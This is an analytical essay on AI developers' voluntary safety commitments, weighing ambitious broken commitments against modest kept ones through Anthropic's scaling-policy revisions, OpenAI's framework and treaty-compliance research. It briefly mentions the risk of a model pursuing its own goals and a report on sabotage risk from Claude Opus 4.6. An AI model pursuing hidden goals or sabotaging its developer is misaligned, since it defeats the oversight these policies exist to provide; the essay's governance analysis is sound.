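# Whether an ambitious AI safety commitment that is later broken beats a modest one that is kept

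## AI safety commitments, and what it means for one to be ambitious, kept or broken

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by a company that develops AI models that it will do or refrain from something for the sake of safety. A developer might commit to test every new model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, or to stop training a model that it cannot yet protect from theft. Most commitments are voluntary, which means the developer writes them, judges whether it has met them and can rewrite them. They also vary widely in how much they require. Carrying out some of them would delay a developer by months, while others describe what it already does.

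Demanding AI safety commitments are harder to keep than modest ones. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, committed in September 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and dropped that commitment in February 2026. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this did more good than committing to less and keeping its word would have done, partly because they use "ambitious" and "broken" in different senses.

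### The kinds of commitment

Many AI safety commitments appear in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards those capabilities require. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual parts: how the developer's models might lead to a catastrophe, how it will test for the capabilities that would make one possible, which safeguards each level of capability requires, and how it will make sure it follows the policy. There is no universal standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own level.

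One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which deals with catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to separate policies. It was the first such framework, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Its early versions matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 includes security strong enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

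Safety frameworks often rely on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. The Carnegie Endowment primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can coach a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, well enough to give that person a substantial chance (say, above 10 percent) of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. This last provision is a pause commitment, a commitment to stop developing or deploying a model when the required safeguards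 are not in place. The primer also suggests an escape clause that lets the developer lower its safeguards if a competitor without similar ones is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause, in a footnote.

Developers also make joint commitments to governments. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that, under the accord, companies should monitor their most capable models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that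 it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had jointly committed to publish safety frameworks.

### Ambition as distance from what would have happened anyway

It is hard to tell from the text of a commitment how much it requires. Political scientists had the same difficulty with treaties. By the mid-1990s, one group of scholars had found that states mostly comply with their treaties under very little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the finding but disputed the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether her cuts to the music budget did any harm. She compares concerts in her district with concerts in a district that made no cuts, hears few wrong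 notes in either, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, so a low count of violations may only mean that the treaties required little of them.

Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The same measure works for AI safety commitments. R is the conduct that the commitment requires, and W is what the developer would have done without it. A commitment is ambitious when R is far from W and closing the distance requires a real sacrifice, and modest when R is close to W. Nobody ever observes W. Downs and colleagues suggest approximating it with either the state of affairs on the day of signing or a projection of the trend up to that day, and admit that both are crude.

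Strict wording is a poor guide to this distance. A developer can promise to train nothing more powerful until it has done X, which sounds like a readiness to stop, but if X takes only two weeks, the developer will never have to stop. Loosely worded goals can cover a long distance. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. One is to start research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security.

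A commitment can also be precise without being ambitious. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores whether a framework describes the required processes, not whether those processes are any good. A developer could score well for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that dangerous models fall below it. Precision does help outsiders tell whether a developer has kept its commitment. Alaga and colleagues point out that two people can read a vague commitment and come away with different ideas of what the developer has committed to do.

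Effort is the property most easily mistaken for ambition, because ambitious commitments always take effort to meet. But a commitment can take great effort without being ambitious. Anthropic's current policy commits it to maintain at least the ASL-3 protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Building those protections took great effort, but Williams and Freund call the commitment to maintain them relatively modest because they were already in place. Measured from the day of signing, the distance is about zero. Without the commitment, however, commercial pressure might have led Anthropic to weaken the protections within a year or two, and the distance from that weaker level would be greater. This is why the choice of stand-in for W matters.

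Anthropic may have built the protections because of its 2023 commitment. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes the company as saying that several of its teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. If the 2023 commitment was the reason, it changed the company's practices substantially, and the 2026 commitment maintains that change.

A later case is clearer. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song,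 New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter article, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a decision to delay training by more than a month in a document filed on 26 October, ahead of its stock market listing. If both accounts are right, the delay was a real sacrifice, but Anthropic was going to make it whether or not Amodei wrote about it. The November statement therefore counts as a modest commitment, though the delay itself may still have done good. Amodei's essay also contained a new rule, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. That rule is a better candidate for an ambitious commitment, provided that Anthropic would otherwise have used each model for that research immediately.

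So the same promise can be ambitious for one developer and modest for another. A company that already lets outside evaluators in gives up little by signing the White House accord, while a company that has never done so gives up more. Careful developers, whose W is already high, therefore find it harder to make an ambitious commitment at all. This can look unfair to them, but ambition in this sense is a property of commitments, and a developer with a modest commitment may well be the safest in the industry.

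### Kept, broken, and the two outcomes worth comparing

A developer keeps a commitment by doing what it requires for its intended duration, and breaches it by acting against it while it is still in force. A commitment can also end by revision. Anthropic ended its pause commitment this way, by changing the policy rather than breaching it, though critics still called the commitment broken. If a developer makes an if-then commitment and its models never reach the stated capability, it has kept the commitment without ever being tested. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away can therefore sign without worry, expecting to do little more than run evaluations.

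Setting these complications aside, ambition and outcome combine in four ways.

| | Kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | The developer goes well beyond what it would have done anyway | The developer falls short of a demanding standard, perhaps after covering part of the distance |
| Modest | The developer does roughly what it would have done anyway | The developer fails to do even that |

Two of the four outcomes are easy to judge. If the required measures reduce risk, an ambitious commitment that the developer keeps is the best outcome, and a modest one that it breaks has no merit. The condition matters because a required measure could increase risk. Anthropic now argues, for example, that pausing alone while less careful competitors continued would have made the world less safe. Anyone who accepts this argument should not regret that Anthropic did not pause.

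The other two outcomes are hard to rank because each has something the other lacks. A clean record may reflect low demands. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, observes that states often negotiate "shallow" treaties, which essentially enshrine the status quo, and that violations are then rare. Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, warns that a weak agreement might leave the problem unsolved even if many countries joined it and complied in full. A developer that breaks an ambitious commitment, meanwhile, may still have made real progress. Suppose a developer would have put 10 engineers on security without any commitment. Under an ambitious commitment to have 100, it reaches 40 before giving up. Under a modest commitment to have 15, it would have reached 15. These invented numbers show why counting broken commitments cannot settle which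 outcome is better, since the developer that failed has 25 more engineers on security but has also gone back on its word. It is difficult to judge how much the broken promise detracts from the gain in security staff.

### Judging a record and choosing a commitment

In hindsight, one can ask whether an ambitious commitment that was broken did more good than a modest one that was kept. A developer drafting its next policy faces a different question, because it must choose how ambitious to be before it knows whether it will keep the commitment.

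A little algebra shows how far apart the answers can be. Let K be the value of an ambitious commitment that the developer keeps, B the value of the same commitment broken, and M the value of a modest commitment, which for simplicity the developer is certain to keep. K is larger than M. If the developer will keep the ambitious commitment with probability p, then the ambitious choice is better in expectation when

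pK + (1 − p)B > M.

Let K be the value of an ambitious commitment that is kept, B the value of one that is broken, M the value of a modest commitment that is kept, and p the chance that the ambitious one is kept. If B is at least as large as M, the ambitious commitment is the better choice at any p above zero. If B is smaller than M, it is better only when p exceeds (M − B)/(K − B). For example, if K is 10, M is 3 and B is 1, the ambitious commitment is better when p is above 22 percent, even though the modest one looks better in hindsight whenever the ambitious one fails. If breaking the commitment does harm, so that B is −5, the required chance rises to 53 percent. Comparing B with M in hindsight therefore informs the choice but does not establish p.

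The value of p also depends on how ambitious the commitment is. Downs and colleagues model two states that agree to cut tariffs and punish each other for cheating by suspending the deal. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. These figures are specific to their example, but the general lesson applies to AI commitments. The further a commitment takes a developer from what it would have done anyway, the stronger the penalty must be to make the developer keep it, and a voluntary commitment has no formal penalty.

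Outsiders can still estimate p before the event. Under the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, graders separately assess whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the developer followed it, how difficult that would be, and how likely the developer is to comply. To judge difficulty, they ask whether the necessary technology exists and whether anyone else has done the same thing before. Williams and Freund write that they had already thought Anthropic's pause was unlikely to happen. Developers can also state odds themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would match all the participants in its public bounty programme combined at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It stated "moderate confidence" of success by January 2027, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6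 October. Because this is a single goal that Anthropic graded itself, it is weak evidence of how well the company estimates its own chances.

### The case for each

Those who favour the ambitious commitment hold that it does much of its good before any failure, and that some of that good outlasts the failure. A public goal can make an organisation do work it would otherwise have put off. It can also raise the norm for everyone, since competitors do not like to look careless. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. An ambitious commitment also gives staff and outsiders something definite to hold the developer to. Williams and Freund think that the pause commitment raised the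 reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards, because this would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly regulators. A developer that had committed only to its existing practice would have given the public no cause for anger.

One argument for the modest commitment is that keeping it builds trust. People plan around what a developer says, and thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 change broke promises many had relied on in important decisions. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what competitors did. A developer that commits to little and does it gives people reason to believe its next commitment. It also leaves less room for safety-washing, which means appearing to work on safety to gain trust or avoid regulation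 without a matching change in conduct. Demanding commitments can also distort a developer's judgement while they are still in force. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old one did some things really well but had perverse effects. One such effect, which Williams and Freund describe, is that a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if admitting it may oblige the company to stop.

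## When a revised commitment counts as a broken one

Anthropic ended its pause commitment by revising the policy, which is not a breach under the definitions above. Yet most press coverage said the company was walking back its central safety commitment, and many people who follow the field closely said it had broken its word. If such a revision is not a breach, a developer can avoid breaches by editing its policy whenever the policy becomes inconvenient. Treating it as a breach means judging a developer's conduct against more than its current policy, and somebody has to decide which older texts and staff remarks still count.

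### Five ways to fall short

Suppose a developer commits to give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release, and to publish their findings within two weeks.

The clearest failure is to release a model after 10 days when the commitment was 30. The commitment remains in place, so staff and outsiders can still cite it, measure the shortfall and demand that the next model get the full 30 days.

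A developer that publishes its findings a week late has also broken its commitment, even though it did publish them. The damage depends on what the deadline was for. A week's delay hardly matters if the findings are only for the record, but it matters a good deal if customers were waiting for them. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ran out, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed testing.

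If the commitment has an escape clause that applies when a competitor releases an untested model, and a competitor does so, the developer can cut testing from 30 days to 10 without breaking the commitment. The developer must still meet any duties in the clause, such as publicly admitting that the model is less safe, and must return to 30 days once the competitor starts testing its models. How much such a commitment is worth depends on how narrow the trigger is and who decides that it has occurred.

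The developer can also change the commitment. It might announce in January that testers will get 10 days instead of 30 from next year, and explain why. The 30-day commitment will do no further good once the change takes effect, but people have time to object, resign or stop relying on it. Or the developer might change "30" to "10" on its website, without announcing it, two days before it releases the model. The model then gets the same testing as in the plain breach, and the people who relied on the commitment find out too late to act. But the developer has no breach on its record, so judging developers by counting breaches gives them a reason to prefer the quiet edit.

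How openly a developer revises a commitment is separate from how early it does so. A developer may publicize a change widely but only at the last minute, or put it in a footnote years before it matters. Anthropic's revisions to its policy have combined openness and timing in several of these ways.

### What Anthropic's policy required, version by version

In the first version of its policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training, delay deployment, or both, whenever it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for them. It also committed to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it called its main ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. Anthropic also said that the policy would change. The board had to approve each change after consulting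 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as a new safety level or a slightly different set of tests.

Anthropic said it might loosen the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped, in a case where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would consult governments first and argue its case in public as far as possible. Ordinary commercial rivalry falls well short of such an emergency. In a footnote elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

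The second version, effective 15 October 2024, widened the exception well beyond the first version's case of a reckless rogue state. Anthropic now said that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add only a small risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The first version had instead called for consulting governments beforehand.

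Few casual readers would have noticed the new exception. Anthropic put it in a footnote to the paragraph on who approves policy changes and left it out of its list of the most notable changes. It introduced that list by saying that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On the first page, it still described the policy as a public commitment to do this, and it repeated that description in version 2.1, of March 2025. The exception was public for 16 months before version 3.0, but Anthropic's summary of the policy remained unconditional throughout.

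#### The missing definition of ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic had defined only ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3. It thought definitions of higher levels would become outdated, so it committed instead to define ASL-4, the next tier of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. This included writing tests for the warning signs of ASL-4 capabilities before training any model beyond the point where it triggered the ASL-3 tests.

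The 2024 text was looser. Anthropic wrote that it was working on the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and would assess models against them before deploying any that needed ASL-3 safeguards. In version 2.1, it added thresholds that called for more than ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Critics pointed out that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the 2023 text had required before training. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define the thresholds.

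Anthropic has the stronger argument based on the texts, because it changed the requirement seven months before the release. It could also argue that the condition never clearly arose, because it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without determining that the model needed them. But the 2023 trigger was only a warning sign in testing, not a confirmed capability.

But the commitment to define ASL-4 was an unusual one to revise. Nobody in 2023 could judge whether Anthropic's plans for very dangerous models were adequate, because the plans didn't exist yet. Anthropic offered only an assurance that they would exist before it needed them. When it loosened that assurance, it removed what it had offered in place of the plans.

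#### A footnote about insiders

Another change took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4. Until then, the only employees the ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. In version 2.2, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and described this as a minor revision.

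An innocent explanation is that, according to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even technically skilled employees with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less. A company that finds such an ambiguity should resolve it in writing, and Anthropic published the change. But it chose the easier interpretation days before announcing that it had met the standard. Of Anthropic's known revisions, this one is the most similar to the Tuesday edit.

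#### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest. In the policy, Anthropic said that the previous version had committed it to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did, and that it could no longer follow its recommendations for the industry unilaterally. It would still delay a highly capable model while it had a significant lead, or if it had strong evidence that every relevant competitor could make a convincing case for safety. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones, and now starts from weaker safeguards that it will raise if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

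Anthropic made this change openly, with a long public explanation. It is less clear whether it did so well before the commitment would have constrained it. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others carried on. But Karnofsky says that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and that he knew of no plausible way to have the required security by then without something like a pause, potentially for years.

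A lesser requirement was much closer to taking effect. The old policy required Anthropic to write an affirmative case, meaning a full argument that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold and, as Williams and Freund note, the commitment to write the case. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covers some of what the case would have covered.

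Outsiders got no notice period, though Karnofsky had shown drafts to some people privately. The 2024 text had required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect. Version 3.0 took effect the day it was published, and Anthropic changed the rule in that version to allow this. Revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic revised the policy four times between September 2023 and February 2026, including version 3.0, and four more times by version 3.4 on 8 July.

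### The dispute over whether version 3.0 was a breach

Karnofsky defends the revision by arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He grants that people easily got the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably, and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Had he known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable, he would have argued for a far less ambitious first version. He wants readers to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is worse. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy at will, since this change took a year from when he started pushing for it in February 2025.

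Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, remembers the earlier years differently. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He had been asking them about a separate alleged assurance that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. They told him that any such assurance had been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. Habryka makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose own statements to him he found clear and consistent. He objects that if the commitment had always depended on competitors, Anthropic could have written that into the policy.

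Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once publicly insisted to a critic that the policy made very clear under what conditions the company would pause. After version 3.0, he explained that he had only been describing the conditions for pausing, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. His explanation is consistent with what he said, but someone who asks when a company will stop and receives a definite list of conditions will usually assume that the list will still apply when those conditions are met.

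Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, considers the commitment broken because people relied on it, including in decisions about their careers and about whether to support Anthropic. Karnofsky accepts that this is probably partly true but has seen few specifics about who said what and who acted on it. It is fair to ask for those specifics, and most of the evidence so far is testimony about private conversations. Mowshowitz also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it. He says that hardly anyone thinks the company should pause purely because it once said it would, and he doesn't think so either. Someone who misses a wedding to drive an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing but still owes the couple an explanation. Similarly, even if all of Karnofsky's arguments about the merits of the change succeed, they show that Anthropic was right to change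 course but don't settle whether it broke a commitment by doing so.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, take a middle position. They point out that the escape clause made all of the old commitments conditional in principle, but they say Anthropic gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it. In their view, the company could instead have paused and fallen behind, or kept the commitment and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. They prefer that it dropped the commitment and said why.

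The escape clause supports Anthropic less than it first appears to. Under version 2, it applied only if a competitor without proper safeguards reached a dangerous threshold first, or was about to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may reach the threshold first, with weaker safeguards than the old policy required, unless one of its two conditions for delay applies. The old clause did not cover that. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own statement that the old policy applied regardless of other developers. The defence therefore has to rest on the general power to amend the policy.

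Anthropic had disclosed from the first day that it could change its commitment, and critics who ignore this are asking for a kind of commitment the company never offered. Habryka objects that a developer has not committed to pause if it can change the commitment, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should say that it "intends" things instead. These objections go a little too far, because a commitment that takes a year of argument and a board vote to remove is harder to abandon than an intention, and it constrains the company in the meantime. But the people who had relied on the policy had no say in changing it, since everyone with a vote was inside the company or on its board, and even the Trust had only a right to be consulted.

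### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The highest level of danger in both versions is "Critical". For cybersecurity, the 2025 version defines this level roughly as a model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

In 2023 OpenAI scored models' risk before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if the post-safeguard score was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was High or lower. Safeguards therefore had to lower a Critical model's score by two levels before release and by one before further development. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the post-safeguard score. A Critical model now needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, both during development and at release,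 and OpenAI would halt further development until it had defined a Critical standard of safeguards. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

It is unclear whether this change lowered the standard. The halt is at least as strict as anything in the 2023 text, but OpenAI replaced a fixed result that safeguards had to achieve with its own judgement of whether they are sufficient.

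The same conduct could comply with one of the two texts and violate the other. Suppose OpenAI places a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity and pauses some of its work on the model while it strengthens its controls. It then releases a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and gives the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers.

Whether this would meet the 2025 requirement depends partly on when OpenAI specified its Critical standard. Resuming development of the model before specifying the standard would be a breach. If the standard was already in place and the safeguards were sufficient, the text would not require a longer halt. Under the 2023 text, the restricted public version might score "medium" after safeguards, but a version with its full cyber capabilities seems less likely to score that low, even if only a small group of testers had access.

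If OpenAI fully met the 2025 text in such a case but would have failed the 2023 text, it would have kept the later commitment, but it would be misleading to say it had kept the earlier one. The same applies to Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard after the footnote about insiders. A fair record lists the original commitment as withdrawn and the replacement as kept, with credit only for what the replacement required.

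The reason for the change matters too. A requirement may be lowered because the developer has learned that it does little for safety, or because the developer cannot meet it. Anthropic says it will try not to make the goals in its new roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Often both reasons apply. Anthropic's change from testing every three months to every six was a sensible response to rushed work, and it also replaced a deadline the company had missed with one it could easily meet.

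### A test for revisions

A developer breaches a commitment, however slightly, if it acts outside the text in force at the time. A developer that stays within the text can still break faith with the people the commitment was meant for when it revises it. This happens if the developer's summaries, executives or staff encouraged those people to expect more than the text guaranteed, and the developer knew or should have known this but did not correct them early enough for them to act on the correction.

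Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 fail the first step, but the breach was trivial and the company reported it itself. The change to ASL-4 passes the first step but does poorly on the last. Anthropic made the change seven months ahead, which was early enough, but did not include it in its list of notable changes. The problem with the footnote about insiders is mostly timing, since a week is too short for anyone outside the company to respond.

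The pause commitment is the hardest of these to judge. The texts allowed Anthropic to remove it. Many people believed that it would hold, partly because Anthropic's summaries were unconditional and, if Habryka's account is right, because employees told them so. The company did not clearly correct them until it removed the commitment, 29 months after making it. Removing it before any pause was due spared people a worse surprise, though they had already made decisions based on it. On this evidence, Anthropic did not breach the policy, but people who relied on its assurances can still fairly say that it broke a commitment to them.

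Whether a revised commitment counts as broken can depend on the audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, says he never believed the policy at all, so he lost nothing when it changed. An engineer who joined Anthropic because a colleague described the pause as binding did lose something, even if the engineer could have read the footnote.

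## Effects of a failed ambitious commitment on the developer that made it

Anthropic never paused under its pause commitment, but its staff worked under it for 29 months. In that time they built safeguards, set priorities and judged how dangerous their models were, knowing what the policy would require if a model crossed a threshold. Any good the commitment did inside the company came from changing that work, and it continues only to the extent that those changes have lasted. Counting kept and broken commitments, whether by AI developers or by states, does not measure these changes.

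### What a clean record can hide

States may comply with treaties because they chose easy commitments. Downs and colleagues found that well-known treaties often required very little. SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, cut the number of missile launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what both countries had planned. The Montreal Protocol required large cuts in chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but most of the cuts made by the mid-1990s had come before countries ratified it. Full compliance with either treaty would be weak evidence that states restrain themselves when restraint is difficult.

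An ambitious agreement can have a poor compliance record. Scholars of arms control regard the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms control agreement, and it had the most compliance problems. The US Navy converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Downs and colleagues cite these violations as evidence that states cheat deliberately. But a carrier 9 percent over the limit may still be smaller than the one the navy would have built without a treaty, so the violations alone do not show that the treaty failed.

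The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise reply that states seldom break treaties on purpose. More often, they say, the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or circumstances change. If that is right, a demanding treaty needs clear wording, technical help and openness more than punishment. One of their best examples is oil pollution at sea. Between 1954 and 1978, tankers discharged at least three times as much oil as the rules allowed, and sometimes thirty times as much. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, and almost all owners complied, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Downs and colleagues answer that punishment explains much of this compliance, because ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. But they also think new technology, shifting prices and new ideas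 have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

Anthropic's experience supports parts of each account. A fine would not have settled the disagreement among staff over the ASL-3 security standard, or produced the defences that the higher levels called for. But Anthropic could have met its commitment by pausing, which Karnofsky thinks would have been a bad idea on the merits. This was a judgement that the burden of complying outweighed the benefit, which is what Downs and colleagues would expect when a commitment is deep and nobody enforces it.

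### The White House commitments

Compliance figures for AI companies are open to the same doubts as those for treaties, and to some others. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple added its name in 2024. The companies committed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish what their models can and cannot do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (The detailed results put this average at 23 percent,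 because they give Palantir full marks for weight security while the summary lists it among the zeros.)

The scores measure what companies have disclosed. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and awarded a point only if they found enough evidence in it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to tell the public anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. This matters most for the commitment on securing model weights, because a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves.

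High scores can also be misleading. The average score for watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated content was 92 percent, but many companies earned those points without doing anything, because they make no audio or image models. Among the eight companies that do, the average was 84 percent. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 24 percent of the scores, partly because the wording of the commitments makes it unclear what something like "protecting children" requires. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

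The scores also don't measure what the commitments caused, because nobody knows how the same companies would have scored without them. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, for example, but companies might have done that anyway because it advertises the models. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case their higher average partly reflects what they were doing before they signed. Scores from before July 2023, or scores for similar companies that never signed, would help to separate the effect of signing from the effect of earlier practices. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether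 anything changed.

Even so, the low scores are a reason not to assume that companies will keep a commitment just because it is modest. None of the 16 got the point for supporting efforts to help citizens understand the technology, though such support would have cost a large company very little. A fair comparison should allow for some modest commitments being broken too.

### How much has to survive

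The comparison depends on whether the gains from the failed attempt last. Suppose safety effort is measured from 0 to 100, and a developer with no commitment would reach 30. With a modest commitment, which it keeps, it reaches 35. With an ambitious commitment, it aims for 90 and fails. If the gains from the attempt last, effort settles at 50. If they collapse, perhaps because staff lose heart and managers move the money elsewhere, effort settles at 25, lower than if the developer had made no commitment.

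Let q be the chance that the gains last. The average effort after a failure is then

50q + 25(1 − q) = 25 + 25q.

This is more than 35 when 25q is more than 10, so the failed commitment does better on average when q is above 0.4. It can do better even if the gains are somewhat more likely to collapse than to last. These numbers are invented, and changing them changes the threshold. If a collapse takes effort down to 10 instead of 25, the threshold rises to 0.625. If instead the developer keeps its modest commitment only half the time and otherwise stays at 30, the modest average drops to 32.5 and the threshold to 0.3.

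These figures leave out the time before the failure. If effort stays at 50 for two years under the ambitious commitment and then collapses to 25, it is first 15 points above the level a modest commitment would have produced, then 10 points below it. After three years, the shortfall cancels the earlier gain. This comparison may overstate the benefit of the ambitious commitment, because the early effort protects weaker models and the collapse comes when the models are more dangerous.

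A larger assumption is that each point of effort adds the same amount of safety. Security often doesn't work like that. A thief needs only one way in, so a developer that fixes half of its weaknesses may still have its weights stolen. Suppose that effort below 80 gives no protection at all. The modest commitment at 35 is then worthless, and so is the failed one, whether or not its gains last, which means q no longer matters. But for a developer choosing beforehand, the ambitious commitment is clearly better even with a 5 percent chance of keeping it, because only a developer that keeps it can get past 80.

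The result depends on where the threshold lies.

| Effort needed for protection | Modest commitment, kept (35) | Ambitious commitment, failed (50 or 25) | Better in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or less | Protects | Protects | Equal |
| Above 25, up to 35 | Protects | Protects only if the gains last | Modest |
| Above 35, up to 50 | No protection | Protects only if the gains last | Ambitious |
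| Above 50 | No protection | No protection | Equal |

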